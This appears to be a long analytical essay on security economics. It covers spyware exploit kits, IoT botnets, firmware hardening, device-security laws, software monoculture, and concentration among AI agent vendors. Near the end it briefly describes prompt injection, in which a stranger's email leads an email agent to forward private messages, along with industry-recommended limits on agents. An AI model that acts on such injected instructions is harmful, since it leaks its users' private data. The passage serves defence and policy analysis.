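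Miller's two weeks of part-time work in 2007 would clearly not earn $7 million today. But these prices are advertised offers, not recorded sales, and they also depend on how badly governments want the exploits. Prices can also be high when exploits are plentiful. In May 2020 Zerodium stopped buying several kinds of iPhone exploit for a few months because people were submitting too many. The rise in prices is good evidence that breaking into phones has become harder, but a sevenfold rise doesn't show that phones are seven times as secure.

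Well-funded attackers still pay to break into iPhones. In 2016 Citizen Lab exposed an attempt to put Pegasus, spyware made by the Israeli company NSO Group, on the iPhone of a human rights activist in the United Arab Emirates. Apple has warned users in more than 150 countries about such attacks since 2021, according to Moonlock's *New iPhone Air, iPhone 17 and 17 Pro have an anti-spyware feature*. The attacks have continued since the iPhone 17 came out. Kovacs's *Apple Patches Zero-Day Linked to 'Extremely Sophisticated Attack'* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Apple fixed another flaw that attackers may already have used against selected people.

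### When expensive exploits leak

An exploit is expensive to develop but cheap to copy. A $7 million exploit costs $100,000 per phone if it is used on 70 phones, but only $1 per phone if it is used on seven million. Apple wrote in September 2025 that no widespread malware attack on the iPhone had ever succeeded, and that the only attacks it had seen on the system itself came from spyware costing millions of dollars. By the end of that year, criminals were using one of these tools on a large scale.

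The tool was a kit of 23 exploits called Coruna. Google Threat Intelligence Group first found parts of it in February 2025, when a customer of a surveillance company was using it against selected targets (*Coruna*, 2026). That summer, suspected Russian spies put it on hacked Ukrainian websites, and later in the year a criminal group operating from China used it on a very large number of fake finance sites to steal cryptocurrency. How the kit passed between them is unknown. It worked on versions of iOS released between September 2019 and December 2023, but not on the latest version.

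The kit's makers needed five different ways into the browser, and five ways around the cryptographic checks that Apple had introduced in 2018, to cover a little over four years of iOS releases. The attackers repeatedly found new methods after Apple's updates broke their old ones.

A second set of exploits, DarkSword, soon spread in the same way. It worked on iOS 18.4 to 18.7. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Proliferation of DarkSword* (2026) found several spyware vendors and suspected state groups using it from November 2025. Researchers disclosed it in March 2026, and within a week a version was on the code-sharing site GitHub. Help Net Security's *An Instagram ad was all it took* (2026) describes an infection that began when an advertisement loaded as the victim was scrolling. Other criminals bought expired web addresses from which thousands of sites still loaded scripts, then redirected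 some of those sites' visitors to pages that attacked their iPhones.

The security company iVerify found spyware on 1.07 of every 1,000 consumer iOS devices it monitored, and attributed three-quarters of its detections to criminals. At that rate, about a million of the more than one billion iPhones in use would be infected. The rate for all iPhones is probably different, because people who install a security company's product may be unusually worried or unusually careful, and iVerify benefits from finding threats.

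iVerify also called Coruna the first publicly observed mass exploitation of iOS, according to SecurityWeek. That depends on what counts as "mass". In 2019 Google described hacked websites that had attacked any vulnerable iPhone that visited them, over a period of at least two years, and estimated that the sites had thousands of visitors a week.

An up-to-date iPhone is much safer from these criminal campaigns. ETV Bharat's *Hackers Use Spyware Ads To Turn 6,600 Genuine Websites Into 'Infection Delivery* (2026) reports that the attackers targeted phones without Apple's fixes. iVerify saw several failed attempts in September 2026 to make DarkSword work on iOS 26, according to El Balad's *قد لا تشعر بالاختراق.. DarkSword تعود بنسخة أكثر تخفيا لسرقة أسرار آيفون* (2026) ("You may not notice the hack: DarkSword returns in a stealthier version to steal iPhone secrets"). But if 18% of a billion iPhones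 run an older version, that is 180 million phones, some of them without the necessary fixes. In December 2026 WhatsApp said it would require users with vulnerable versions of iOS to update, as The Hacker News' *WhatsApp to Force iPhone Users to Update iOS as Website-Based Malware Attacks* (2026) reports. WhatsApp can put pressure on people who would otherwise do nothing, as browser makers did when they pushed websites to encrypt their pages.

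### How long the lag lasted

If smartphones came into wide use around 2012, protection against malicious applications, the main danger on PCs, did not lag. Phones already had a sandbox, and most users got their applications from a store that checked them. iPhone owners had over-the-air updates by 2011, so most of them also had little or no lag in protection against attacks on known flaws in the phone's own software. For most Android owners, that lag was at least several years, and it may not be over. Google's monthly fixes began in 2015, and in late 2025 only about 58% of Android devices ran a version that still received them in full.

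Nobody can yet say when targeted attacks using flaws unknown to Apple and Google will end. The closest thing to a fix is Lockdown Mode, an iPhone setting introduced in 2022 that turns off features spyware often exploits. Coruna did not attack phones that had it on. But Lockdown Mode blocks most message attachments and makes some websites work badly, so Apple leaves it off by default and recommends it only to the few people likely to be targets.

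## Connected household devices

Home routers, security cameras, video recorders and television boxes are small computers that are permanently connected to the internet. Unlike Apple, many of their makers earn nothing from a device after selling it. In 2016 attackers took over hundreds of thousands of these devices by trying a short list of factory passwords. In March 2026 American prosecutors were still trying to break up networks of hijacked household devices that were several times larger.

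### Mirai

A botnet is a group of hijacked machines that one operator controls. Operators often use botnets for denial-of-service attacks, in which the machines send a website so much traffic that real visitors can't get through. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis, April and colleagues, 2017) uses seven months of network records to reconstruct the history of Mirai, the first botnet of household devices to become notorious for such attacks.

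Mirai tried internet addresses more or less at random until it found a device that accepted remote logins. It then guessed up to ten username and password pairs from a built-in list of 62. Many were factory defaults that were the same on every unit of a model and that owners had never changed. Each infected device then searched for others.

Mirai infected its first devices on 1 August 2016 and reached 64,500 within 20 hours. The number of infected devices stayed between 200,000 and 300,000 for most of September. It peaked at about 600,000 in late November, after a new version began to exploit a flaw in some routers, then fell to around 100,000 by the end of February 2017.

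On 21 September 2016, Mirai hit the website of the security journalist Brian Krebs with 623 gigabits of traffic per second, 35 times the average of earlier attacks on his site. A month later it attacked Dyn, a company that helps browsers find the network address behind a website's name. This made Amazon, Netflix, PayPal, Reddit and Twitter hard to reach. The same attackers were also targeting PlayStation and other gaming services, and Antonakakis and colleagues suspect that the disruption to Dyn's other customers was incidental.

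Device makers had warning before Mirai, because a botnet called Carna had used default passwords to take over about 420,000 devices by 2012. They could also have fixed the problem cheaply by printing a different password on each unit's label or having the owner choose one during setup. Mirai is therefore good evidence for the weak claim.

### Who paid for the attacks

Hijacked cameras kept recording for their owners. If 200,000 devices took part in the attack on Krebs, each had to send only about three megabits per second, less than a typical high-definition video stream, so few owners would have noticed. The makers had already been paid for the devices, and the harm fell on the websites under attack and the companies that defended them.

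The victims were also often in a different country from the infected devices. Brazil, Colombia and Vietnam had about 41% of the infected devices at the time of the Krebs attack, while half of Mirai's targets were in the United States. Owners of infected video recorders were in the same position as the computer owner in Varian's example, who was unwilling to pay to protect Amazon.

One maker, a Chinese supplier of camera parts called Xiongmai, recalled some products it had sold in the United States. But most of the effective action seems to have come from telephone and internet companies. In November 2016, the new version of Mirai cut off about 900,000 Deutsche Telekom customers. The company had angry customers and a way to send updates to their routers, so it patched them quickly. Telefónica Colombia's network had the most infections in September, but by the end of February they had fallen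 by 98.5%. Antonakakis and colleagues took this as a sign that some operators had stepped in.

### Why the market did not correct it

A few companies control the most sensitive software on PCs and phones, but household devices come from many makers, and each may assemble its software differently. Many devices had no automatic updates, and their makers often had no way to contact the owners.

Updates are also expensive for a company that sells cheap hardware. In a made-up example, a maker sells 50,000 cameras at a profit of $2 each, or $100,000 in total. Paying one engineer $50,000 a year to write updates would use up that profit in two years, and some owners will keep the camera for ten. A large maker can spread the cost over many models, but it still has little reason to pay for updates in a lemons market like this one.

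An update system also gives attackers a new target. The flaw in Deutsche Telekom's routers was in their remote management system, which the company also used to send updates. Even so, the company could fix its routers within days, while the owner of a camera that the manufacturer no longer supports can only unplug it.

### Fifteen years of firmware

Firmware is the software that a maker installs on a device. The Cyber Independent Testing Lab, a small American non-profit, checked whether newer firmware was better built. Schneier's *Measuring the Security of IoT Devices* reports that in 2019 the lab analysed 4,956 firmware versions for 1,294 products from 22 makers, dating from March 2003 to January 2019.

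The lab looked for exploit mitigations such as random memory addresses, which the first iPhone also lacked. Programmers can usually turn these on with a setting in the tool that builds the program. Sarah Zatko, the lab's chief scientist, told the security publication CSO that leaving them off was "benign neglect", because nobody thought turning them on was their job (Computerworld, *IoT vendors ignore basic security best practices, research finds*).

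Boing Boing's *Assessing the security of devices* (2019) reported that every maker's practices had worsened over time. The lab's own summary of its earlier results, in InfoconDB's *Ground Truth*, is less negative. It reports that updates to a given product removed protections more often than they added them, but that many protections were more common in firmware from 2018 than from 2012. Random addresses were the main exception.

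In a larger 2022 study, *Building Embedded Systems Like It's 1996*, Yu, Del Nin and colleagues collected 18,020 firmware files from 38 suppliers and managed to unpack 10,685 of them. They compared the roughly three million programs inside with programs from Debian, a version of Linux for ordinary computers.

| Protection | Device programs | Debian programs |
|---|---|---|
| Check for overwritten memory before a function returns | 29.7% | 85.3% |
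| Some or all of the program's address table is read-only | 18.3% | 98.1% |
| No running instructions from the stack, a part of memory for temporary data | 76.2% | 99.7% |
| Safer versions of risky copying functions | 22.5% | 55.6% |
| Program can load at a random address | 11.6% | 94.0% |

Most of the industry does worse than these figures. Two makers of storage devices, QNAP and Synology, supplied most of the programs that had the first protection. Without their programs, the share with that protection drops from 29.7% to 3.3%.

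Only the use of stack protection clearly increased, from almost no programs before 2010 to nearly all in the latest firmware. Yu and colleagues attribute most of this increase to newer versions of Linux. The other shares rose and fell depending on which makers released a lot of firmware in a given year.

They also compared the first and last versions of 699 products. The share of programs that check for overwritten memory rose in 83 products and fell in 121, which supports the lab's finding that updates often remove protections, but it stayed the same in the other 495. When they followed about 280,000 individual programs through successive updates, only 438 gained this protection and 284 lost it.

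Makers probably left out the protections for mundane reasons. They copied the same finished programs from product to product, so each program appeared in about eleven firmware files on average. The Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, was typically more than five years old when a maker built it into a device. Zatko saw no good reason to omit the protections, but on a small test computer, all five together slowed programs by about 11% and made them 17% larger. Yu and colleagues chose not to question the makers, so they could not confirm which reason mattered most.

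None of these protections would have stopped the original Mirai, which logged in with a valid password. The two studies are therefore only indirect evidence about this kind of attack, since they show how careful manufacturers were in general.

### The botnets of 2025 and 2026

Someone published Mirai's source code in September 2016, and other criminals have built on it since. In March 2026 the United States, Canada and Germany acted against four botnets described in court documents as variants of Mirai. The largest were Aisuru, active since at least August 2024, and its offshoot Kimwolf. The Hacker News' *DoJ Disrupts 3 Million-Device IoT Botnets* (2026) gives a total of at least three million devices for the four, five times Mirai's peak. Such counts are rough, and Help Net Security's *Authorities disrupt four IoT botnets behind record DDoS attacks* (2026) gives a range of one to four million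 for Aisuru and Kimwolf alone.

Most of Kimwolf's devices were cheap, off-brand televisions and TV boxes that run Android. Home routers, which normally block connections from outside, had shielded many such devices. Kimwolf's operators got around the routers by using residential proxy networks, which route strangers' internet traffic through devices in people's homes. Through these proxies, they reached other devices in the same home. According to The Hacker News' *AISURU/Kimwolf Botnet Launches Record-Setting 31.4 Tbps DDoS Attack* (2026), one of these networks had recruited devices through at least 600 Android apps, often without the owners' knowledge.

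Some connected devices are sold with malicious software already on them. In July 2025 Google sued the operators of BadBox 2.0, a botnet of more than ten million Android devices, many of them infected this way. The operators used the botnet mainly for advertising fraud. The devices ran a version of Android but lacked Google's certification, so their owners benefited little from the improvements behind Android's better security record on phones.

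In late 2025 Aisuru and Kimwolf produced the largest denial-of-service attack made public until then. It reached 31.4 terabits per second, about 50 times the size of the attack on Krebs. Most reports date it to November, though Techzine's *Aisuru botnet breaks DDoS record with 31.4 Tbps attack* gives 19 December. The attack lasted 35 seconds, and the internet company Cloudflare blocked it automatically, without triggering an internal alert.

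Attack size is a poor measure of harm. Large websites can now withstand far more traffic than they could in 2016, because companies like Cloudflare have built the capacity to absorb it. Phone cloning ended in a similar way, with operators protecting customers from inside the network while the old phones stayed in use. Smaller targets have less protection, and some victims of the four botnets reported losses of tens of thousands of dollars.

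The police action in March 2026 does not seem to have ended the problem. *Arelion says Aisuru drives one third of DDoS traffic* (Tarre, 2026) reported in July that Aisuru was responsible for about a third of the attack traffic on one large international network, though some of that traffic may predate the police action. According to *Attackers are steering their botnets with greater precision and control* (Woollacott, 2026), law enforcement had reduced the number of attacks by September, but the attacks had become more intense, partly because attackers were using hijacked cloud servers as well as household devices.

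### The legal response, and how long it took

If an attack harms neither the makers nor the owners of the devices used in it, a government can make the makers responsible for security. California did so in January 2020, a little over three years after the attack on Krebs. Its law requires makers of connected devices to give each unit its own password or make the user set one. Britain's Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act has banned universal default passwords on consumer devices since 29 April 2024. It also requires makers to publish a contact for reporting flaws and state how long they will provide security updates. The law sets no minimum period, but buyers can compare the periods that makers state.

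The British rules took effect seven years and seven months after the attack on Krebs. They address the weakness Mirai exploited, but would probably do less against Kimwolf, which relied on proxy software inside the home.

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act goes much further. It covers nearly all hardware and software that connects to another device or a network, and its duties arrive in stages:

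| Stage | Date | Time since the attack on Krebs |
|---|---|---|
| British password ban applies | 29 April 2024 | 7.6 years |
| EU law enters into force | 10 December 2024 | 8.2 years |
| EU reporting duties apply | 11 September 2026 | 10.0 years |
| EU design and update duties apply | 11 December 2027 | 11.2 years |

Much of the European delay came before the law was proposed. According to Bright Defense's *EU Cyber Resilience Act 2026 Reporting Deadline*, the European Commission published its draft on 15 September 2022. That was almost exactly six years after the attack. Negotiation took about two more years, and manufacturers then had three years to prepare.

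For now, manufacturers have to report severe security incidents and any flaw in their products that attackers are using. itcko's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) gives deadlines of 24 hours for a first warning and 72 hours for a fuller notice. A final report on a flaw is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available. In *Get Ready* (2026), the law firm Skadden expects this to put more pressure on companies to repair flaws, since regulators will know about them.

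From December 2027, new products must also have secure default settings, and manufacturers must fix flaws for at least five years, unless people are likely to use the product for less time. These duties address the missing updates as well as the passwords. Some products that are especially important for security may also need an outside assessment before sale, according to Cyber Exchange's *From Across the Channel*.

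The European design rules don't apply yet, so there is no evidence that they make devices safer. Many companies may not be preparing for them. Greenbone's *The September 2026 CRA Deadline* (2026) cites a survey by the Linux Foundation and a partner in which 66% of software producers were unfamiliar with the law, a larger share than the year before. Greenbone sells security products and so benefits when manufacturers are worried, but it didn't conduct the survey.

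The British law has had more time, but none of the botnet figures shows whether it has worked, because they cover the whole world and include devices that people bought before 2024. A better test would be to compare the passwords on devices sold in Britain before and after the law.

Neither the British nor the European law requires makers to redesign devices already in people's homes. Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* explains that the European design rules will generally cover a product sold before 11 December 2027 only if somebody substantially modifies it after that date. If people keep devices for ten years and replace a tenth of them each year, devices sold under the new rules won't outnumber older ones in Europe until about the end of 2032. That would be 16 years after Mirai and roughly 20 years after connected cameras and recorders became common.

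## What happens to security when a few vendors dominate

Some people expect AI agents to become safer once a few vendors dominate, because a dominant vendor can fix a problem for many users at once. Microsoft, for example, could turn on the Windows firewall for everyone who installed one update, while no single company could repair the cameras that the Mirai malware took over. Others expect the opposite, because a flaw in a dominant product exposes nearly everyone at once.

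### The case for and against a dominant vendor

Much security work costs about the same however many people use the product. If a vendor spends $100 million a year on it, that is $100 per user with a million users, but 10 cents with a billion. A large vendor also has a reputation to lose. It can change a default or release a patch for all its users, and it can push outsiders to improve, as browser makers did when they pressed websites to adopt HTTPS.

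A dominant vendor may also be able to delay a release to fix more bugs. *Sell First, Fix Later* (Arora, Caulkins and Telang, 2003) models a company deciding when to release a product that still has bugs. Developing a patch costs about the same for a thousand customers as for a million, so it is profitable to release early and fix the product once it has more users. In the model, a monopolist releases its product later and with fewer bugs than would be best for society. When two companies compete, the one with the more valuable product releases it earlier and with more bugs, then spends more on patches. Its customers benefit only if attackers don't exploit the bugs before they are patched.

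The opposing argument is that in a monoculture, where most users run the same software, one flaw exposes nearly all of them. Freedom to Tinker (2004), a technology policy blog, called the extra risk of using a common product the "monoculture penalty". Attackers prefer to target common products, as they did with Windows, and malware spreads faster among the users of those products. Even if two products are equally well made, a worm that tries computers at random can succeed in nine of ten attempts against a product with 90% of the market, but in only one of ten against a product with 10%.

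Dominance can also weaken a vendor's incentive to improve security. If switching to another vendor is hard, customers will stay after a security failure, and the vendor will lose little business even if its reputation suffers.

### The 2003 paper on Microsoft

*CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003) is the best-known case against a software monoculture. Seven security specialists published it six weeks after the Blaster worm appeared. They cited an estimate that Windows had 94% of the American consumer market in 2002.

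Their main fear was what they called cascade failure, in which an attack spreads from one machine to the next faster than anyone can stop it. Organisations normally prepare for breakdowns by keeping spare equipment, but a worm that can infect one PC can also infect an identical spare. Only a different kind of computer is a useful backup, for the same reason that farmers plant more than one crop.

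Geer and colleagues also blamed Microsoft's dominance for the flaws themselves. They argued that Microsoft tied Windows, Office and Internet Explorer together so tightly that customers could not replace any one of them, and that this made the software needlessly complex. They assumed that complexity grows with the square of the amount of code. Since Microsoft's systems had four to six times as much code as competing ones, they concluded that Microsoft's should have 15 to 35 times as many flaws. This is the weakest step in the paper, because it relies on a rule of thumb that they did not check against any count of flaws.

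They proposed that no operating system should run on more than half of the computers in a government or a critical industry. They also wanted Microsoft to publish the details that competitors needed to make compatible products, and to offer Office on other systems, so that customers could leave. They saw little use in splitting Microsoft into an operating system company and an applications company, since each would still be a monopoly.

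One observation by Geer and colleagues supports the opposing view, that concentration helps security. Microsoft had recently begun to delay products for security reasons, and they took this as proof of monopoly power because only a company without serious rivals could risk being late. Having won the race that Anderson described, Microsoft was using some of the resulting freedom to improve security.

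The trade association CCIA, which published the paper, had opposed Microsoft in American and European competition cases. CCIA added an introduction accusing Microsoft of breaking the law, but said the authors had reached their conclusions independently. Geer lost his job as chief technical officer of the security company @stake. According to EDRi, a European digital rights group, @stake said he had not obtained its approval for a report that contradicted the company's views. CCIA had an interest in the paper's conclusion, but that doesn't affect whether the argument about worms is correct.

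### How much diversity helps

Some critics agreed that monocultures were dangerous but doubted that diversifying was a good remedy. RedMonk's *monoculture or mass hysteria* (2003) pointed out that a company with two operating systems has to keep track of the flaws in both. Bradner (2004) calculated that if an organisation used ten systems with no shared code, a flaw in one would endanger only about 10% of its machines. But he could not think of more than three systems that an organisation could realistically use on its PCs, so he called the talk of monocultures "accurate but irrelevant".

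Bruce Schneier, who co-wrote the 2003 paper with six others, later listed several flaws in its argument. In *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture*, Schneier (2010) noted that biological diversity comes from millions of different genomes, and that by this standard "two is little better than one". He thought one system set up by experts was much safer than two set up by people with less expertise.

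Dividing computers between two operating systems can make total failure much less likely, even if the average loss stays the same. Suppose, for illustration, that an attacker has a 10% chance of being able to break into any given operating system, independently of the others. A company that uses one system has a 10% chance of losing all its computers. If it divides them equally between two systems, it has a 1% chance of losing them all and an 18% chance of losing half. Either way, it loses 10% of its computers on average. A hospital might gladly accept a higher chance of losing half its computers to reduce the chance of losing them all.

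The benefit disappears if the attacker can use one half of the network to get into the other. The company with two systems then has a 19% chance of losing everything, almost twice the risk it would have with one.

### Birman and Schneider's reply

In *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context* (2009), Birman and Schneider argued that the usual warning about monocultures was oversimplified and misleading. Two years earlier, the two Cornell computer scientists had held a workshop for the US Air Force, which planned to run almost exactly the same software on all its new desktop computers. The workshop report, *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software* (Schneider, 2008), distinguished three kinds of attack by what the attacker exploits.

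| Attack | What the attacker exploits | Effect of using the same software everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration attack | A mistake in how someone set up the computer | Helps, because experts can prepare one setup carefully |
| Technology attack | A flaw in the software itself | Harms, because every computer has the flaw |
| Trust attack | One computer's trust in another | Can help, because a mixed network gives the attacker more ways in |

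They recommended that the Air Force go ahead but move quickly to Windows Vista, which put parts of the operating system at random memory addresses. An attack written for one PC's memory layout would often crash on another. This gives a monoculture some of the benefits of diversity without having to manage several systems.

Random addresses stop an attack only some of the time, and a blocked attack may still crash the program, which is bad if a system has to keep running. They also don't protect against a flaw in a shared standard. If a web standard lets pages do something dangerous, every browser that follows it has the problem, whoever wrote it. Schneider therefore describes successful standards as a form of monoculture.

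The advice was based on the assumption that most attacks exploited configuration mistakes. The workshop's participants believed this but had no data, and suggested that the National Security Agency could check. They also expected attackers to switch to other methods once the easy mistakes were gone.

Their reply is convincing for the Air Force, which employs experts and can tell everyone what to install, but less so for the world's home PCs, which were Geer and colleagues' main concern. Those PCs had the same flaws but no common administrator to set them up properly. Windows got some of the benefits of central management only when Microsoft itself began to change defaults and install updates automatically.

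Identical computers can also send each other warnings. In *Homogeneity as an Advantage*, Briesemeister, Dawson and colleagues proposed a system in which many copies of an application share information about faults and attacks, so that other copies can recover or defend themselves. This works best when the copies are alike, because a fix for one should then work for all.

### Whether competition speeds up patches

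Vendors sometimes share code, so one flaw can affect several of their products. In *Competition and patching of security vulnerabilities*, Arora, Forman and colleagues (2010) used these shared flaws to test whether competition makes vendors release patches faster. Using data from 2000 to 2003, they compared patch times for flaws that affected many companies and flaws that affected few, and found that vendors were faster when rivals had the same flaw.

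Companies in other markets also affected how quickly vendors patched flaws. When one vendor releases a patch, attackers can study it to learn about the flaw, so every other vendor with that flaw has to hurry to release its own patch.

*Competitive and Strategic Effects in the Timing of Patch Release* (Arora, Forman and colleagues, 2005), an earlier version of the study, estimated the size of these effects. Competition for customers brought a patch forward by 52 days on average, and the threat that another vendor would reveal the flaw brought it forward by about 24. But a vendor with 10% higher sales of the product also released its patch about 2.5 days sooner. If each further 10% had the same effect, a vendor with twice the sales would be about 18 days faster.

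Jo (2017), in *The effect of competition intensity on software security*, reached a different result for web browsers. Jo began with a model in which browsers are free and compete only on security. If n vendors compete and a share B of all users will never switch, each vendor chooses this level of security:

s = √((1 − B) × (n − 1)/n² × a/φ)

Here a is the revenue from each user and φ is the cost of improving security. If a/φ is 1 and every user is willing to switch, the security level is 0.50 with two vendors, 0.43 with four and 0.33 with eight. Each vendor invests less in a crowded market because it has less to gain. With one vendor the level is zero, because its users have nowhere else to go.

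Loyal users can cancel the security benefit of having few vendors. In the model, if three-quarters of users will never switch, two vendors choose a security level of only 0.25, which is lower than eight vendors would choose if every user were willing to switch. The model clearly leaves something out, though, since Microsoft spent heavily on security in 2002 despite having almost the whole PC market.

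Jo then examined 586 browser flaws that vendors patched between 2007 and 2016. Vendors took an average of 100 days to release a patch, and they released patches about five days sooner when the market had one fewer competitor. Three-quarters of the flaws were in Internet Explorer, so the result mostly describes how Microsoft's patching speed changed as the browser market changed.

Jo's estimates imply that a browser with at least 40% of the market took about twice as long to get a patch as other browsers when only four were competing, but about the same time when seven were. The difference was statistically significant under only one of Jo's two methods, so this is fairly weak evidence that dominant vendors become slow to patch.

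These studies don't necessarily contradict each other. Arora and colleagues counted vendors that had to fix the same flaw, while Jo counted all significant browsers in the market, including those without the flaw. A vendor may hurry because a competitor is about to publish a patch, but have little reason to hurry just because there is another browser in the market.

Publicity seems to affect how quickly vendors patch more than the number of competitors does. The programmes that reported these flaws normally gave vendors a few months before publishing the details. When they kept to that schedule, patches arrived about 50 days sooner, ten times the effect of one competitor fewer. The 50-day estimate is probably too high, because a programme may have published on schedule as a result of the vendor patching quickly. But it suggests that an outsider who sets a deadline can get even a company whose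 customers are unlikely to leave to patch faster.

### Amazon's storage defaults

Cloud computing moved this dispute from software on customers' own machines to computers that a few companies run. Amazon opened its storage service, S3, in March 2006. Customers keep files in containers called buckets. Buckets were private by default, but customers could share them, and many misunderstood the settings. One option shared files with "authenticated users", which sounds like the customer's own staff but meant anyone with an Amazon cloud account.

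In June 2017 a security researcher found personal details of about 198 million American voters in an Amazon storage bucket that Deep Root Analytics, a political data company, had left open to the public. Many other companies made similar mistakes. In these cases Amazon's software worked as designed, but the companies had configured it badly, which is the kind of mistake Birman and Schneider expected one expert-made setup to prevent.

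In November 2018 Amazon added a setting called Block Public Access, which keeps a bucket private regardless of its other settings. It soon became the default for buckets created through Amazon's website, but not for those created automatically by programs. Amazon turned it on for all new buckets in April 2023, 17 years after the service opened and more than four years after adding the setting.

This supports both sides of the argument. Amazon could protect every new bucket with a single decision, while no camera maker could do the same for the whole camera market. But Amazon took years to make that decision, probably because many customers' programs relied on the old default. Microsoft had left the Windows firewall off for the same reason. Amazon did not apply the change to existing buckets, some of which hold public web pages. If the service was in wide use by about 2010, the security lag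 was at least eight years, and probably longer for customers with old buckets.

### The Microsoft cloud breach

In May and June 2023, hackers read the email of more than 500 people, including the American commerce secretary, at 22 organisations. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel of officials and industry experts that investigated serious incidents, linked the hackers to China in findings published in April 2024.

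When someone logs in to Microsoft's email service, Microsoft's servers issue a digital pass signed with a secret key. The hackers had obtained one of these keys, so they could make their own passes without knowing anyone's password. The key was meant only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in Microsoft's systems meant that business and government accounts accepted it too. One key could therefore open mailboxes at otherwise unrelated organisations that shared an email provider, a clear example of the danger Geer and colleagues described.

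Microsoft had created the key in 2016 and should have retired it long before the attack. It used to replace such keys by hand, but stopped in 2021 after the process caused an outage, and had not built a system to replace them automatically. Microsoft never established how the hackers got the key. The board found that other large cloud companies had protections Microsoft lacked. It concluded that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion and that the company's security culture was "inadequate".

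The State Department discovered the break-in by examining detailed records of who had opened its email. Microsoft charged extra for these records, so customers on cheaper plans could not have found the break-in the same way. Charging for them looks like the behaviour of a vendor that doesn't fear losing customers. After the attack, Microsoft agreed to provide more of the records at no extra charge.

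Organisations would not necessarily be safer running their own email. In early 2021, hackers exploited flaws in Microsoft's Exchange software on organisations' own servers. Brian Krebs reported that they had broken into at least 30,000 organisations in the United States alone, and each victim had to patch and clean its own server. In the 2023 breach, Microsoft could block the stolen key for everyone at once. However, the 2023 hackers seem to have chosen their victims carefully, and the key might have let them into many more accounts.

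The companies that the board compared favourably with Microsoft included Amazon and Google, which are also very large, so size was not the obvious cause either. The board's findings are therefore better evidence about Microsoft than about market concentration.

*Cybersecurity and Platform Competition* (Arce, 2019) treats security as something platforms compete on, as they do on price. But there is little sign that Microsoft lost cloud business because of the breach, and its cloud revenue grew by 23% in the year to June 2024. Anderson pointed out in *Economics* that cloud services bring a new form of lock-in, because the provider holds all the customer's data. Microsoft did respond to the board's public criticism. A month after the report, its chief executive told staff to put security ahead of new features, and the company tied part of senior executives' pay to progress on security.

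### The CrowdStrike update

The largest failure of this kind so far came from a security vendor, CrowdStrike, and did not involve an attacker. Many large organisations install CrowdStrike's security software on their computers. On Windows, the software runs in the kernel, where a mistake can crash the whole machine.

On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike sent out a file that told its software how to recognise new attacks. The file referred to 21 pieces of information, but the software supplied only 20. When the software looked for the last one, it read memory it should not have, and Windows crashed. Many computers crashed again every time they restarted, so staff had to remove the file by hand. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but by then about 8.5 million computers had crashed, according to Microsoft. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed operations. The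 insurance company Parametrix estimated that the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, lost $5.4 billion.

A system that can protect millions of computers within an hour can also break them just as quickly. Vendors can reduce this risk by releasing updates in stages. If CrowdStrike had first sent the file to 1% of the affected machines and watched them for an hour, about 85,000 would have crashed. It did not stage this type of update, and customers who had chosen to delay new versions of the software could not delay these files. CrowdStrike has since introduced staged releases and given customers more control, but customers in the later stages wait longer for protection against new attacks.

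The CrowdStrike outage hit 8.5 million computers, less than 1% of all Windows machines, but it was serious because the customers included airlines, banks and hospitals. Limiting each operating system to half of the market would not have prevented the damage, and CrowdStrike's share of all PCs would not have looked alarming. Diversity still helped in places, since the faulty file did not affect Macs or Linux machines.

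### Concentration in the market for AI agents

Few companies make the models that AI agents rely on. The investment firm Menlo Ventures estimated in December 2025 that Anthropic received 40% of companies' spending on access to language models, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. Menlo has invested in Anthropic, so its figures deserve some caution. They also measure spending by companies, not the number of people who use agents.

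Economists often measure concentration by summing the squares of companies' market shares. A monopoly scores 1, and a market with many small companies scores close to 0. Menlo's shares for the model market give a score of 0.28 to 0.29, depending on how the remaining 12% is divided. In Jo's data, the browser market scored between 0.25 and 0.58, while Windows's 94% share in 2002 gives at least 0.88. On this measure, the model market looks much more like the browser market than the PC market that worried Geer and colleagues.

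Customers have also switched between models quite easily. Menlo estimated that OpenAI's share was 50% in 2023, almost twice its share in 2025. In Jo's model, vendors have the strongest reason to invest in security when there are few of them and users are willing to leave, which is roughly the situation in Menlo's figures. This may not last, because an agent that has learned a company's routines and has access to its files will be harder to replace than a model that only answers questions. Shares that changed so much in two years may well have changed again in 2026.

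There are many more agent products than model makers, so the products are less diverse than their number suggests. The *2025 AI Agent Index* examined 30 prominent agents and found that most used models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. A flaw in one of these models could therefore affect products from different companies. Some attacks also work on several companies' models.

Agents' connections to other software are even more concentrated. In November 2024 Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol, a common method for connecting an agent to outside data and tools. OpenAI, Google and Microsoft adopted it in 2025. It is an open standard, so no company can use it to lock customers in, but if it has a dangerous feature, most of the industry will have it too. Birman and Schneider saw the same problem in web standards.

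The tools themselves come from many developers, ranging from large companies to hobbyists. By December 2025 Anthropic counted more than 10,000 public servers that offered tools or data through the protocol. A model maker that runs its model in its own data centres can improve it for every user at once, but it can't repair a tool that somebody else wrote carelessly. This part of the market looks more like the market for household devices, where many small makers may have neither the money nor the motive to keep their products secure.

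### What the leading developers have agreed on

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its brief on protecting agents, *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, published on 3 June 2026, draws on discussions with security experts inside and outside the organisation. The brief is good evidence that the leading developers share a view of the problem and the main remedies.

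According to the brief, developers should set fixed limits on which files an agent can reach, which tools it can use and where it can send data, rather than rely on detecting prompt injection. These limits should be outside the model's control so that a misled model cannot bypass them. Other practices include asking the user before an irreversible action and offering a "logged out" mode, in which a browsing agent works without the user's passwords.

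The most concrete advice is about agents that can access private data, read text from strangers and send information out. An email agent can normally do all three, so a stranger's message could make it forward private emails. The brief describes a proposal never to let an agent do all three at once. For example, the user could let the agent read only messages from trusted senders, or send mail only to approved addresses. These restrictions also make the agent less useful, and the brief leaves it to the companies that offer agents to weigh security against usefulness.

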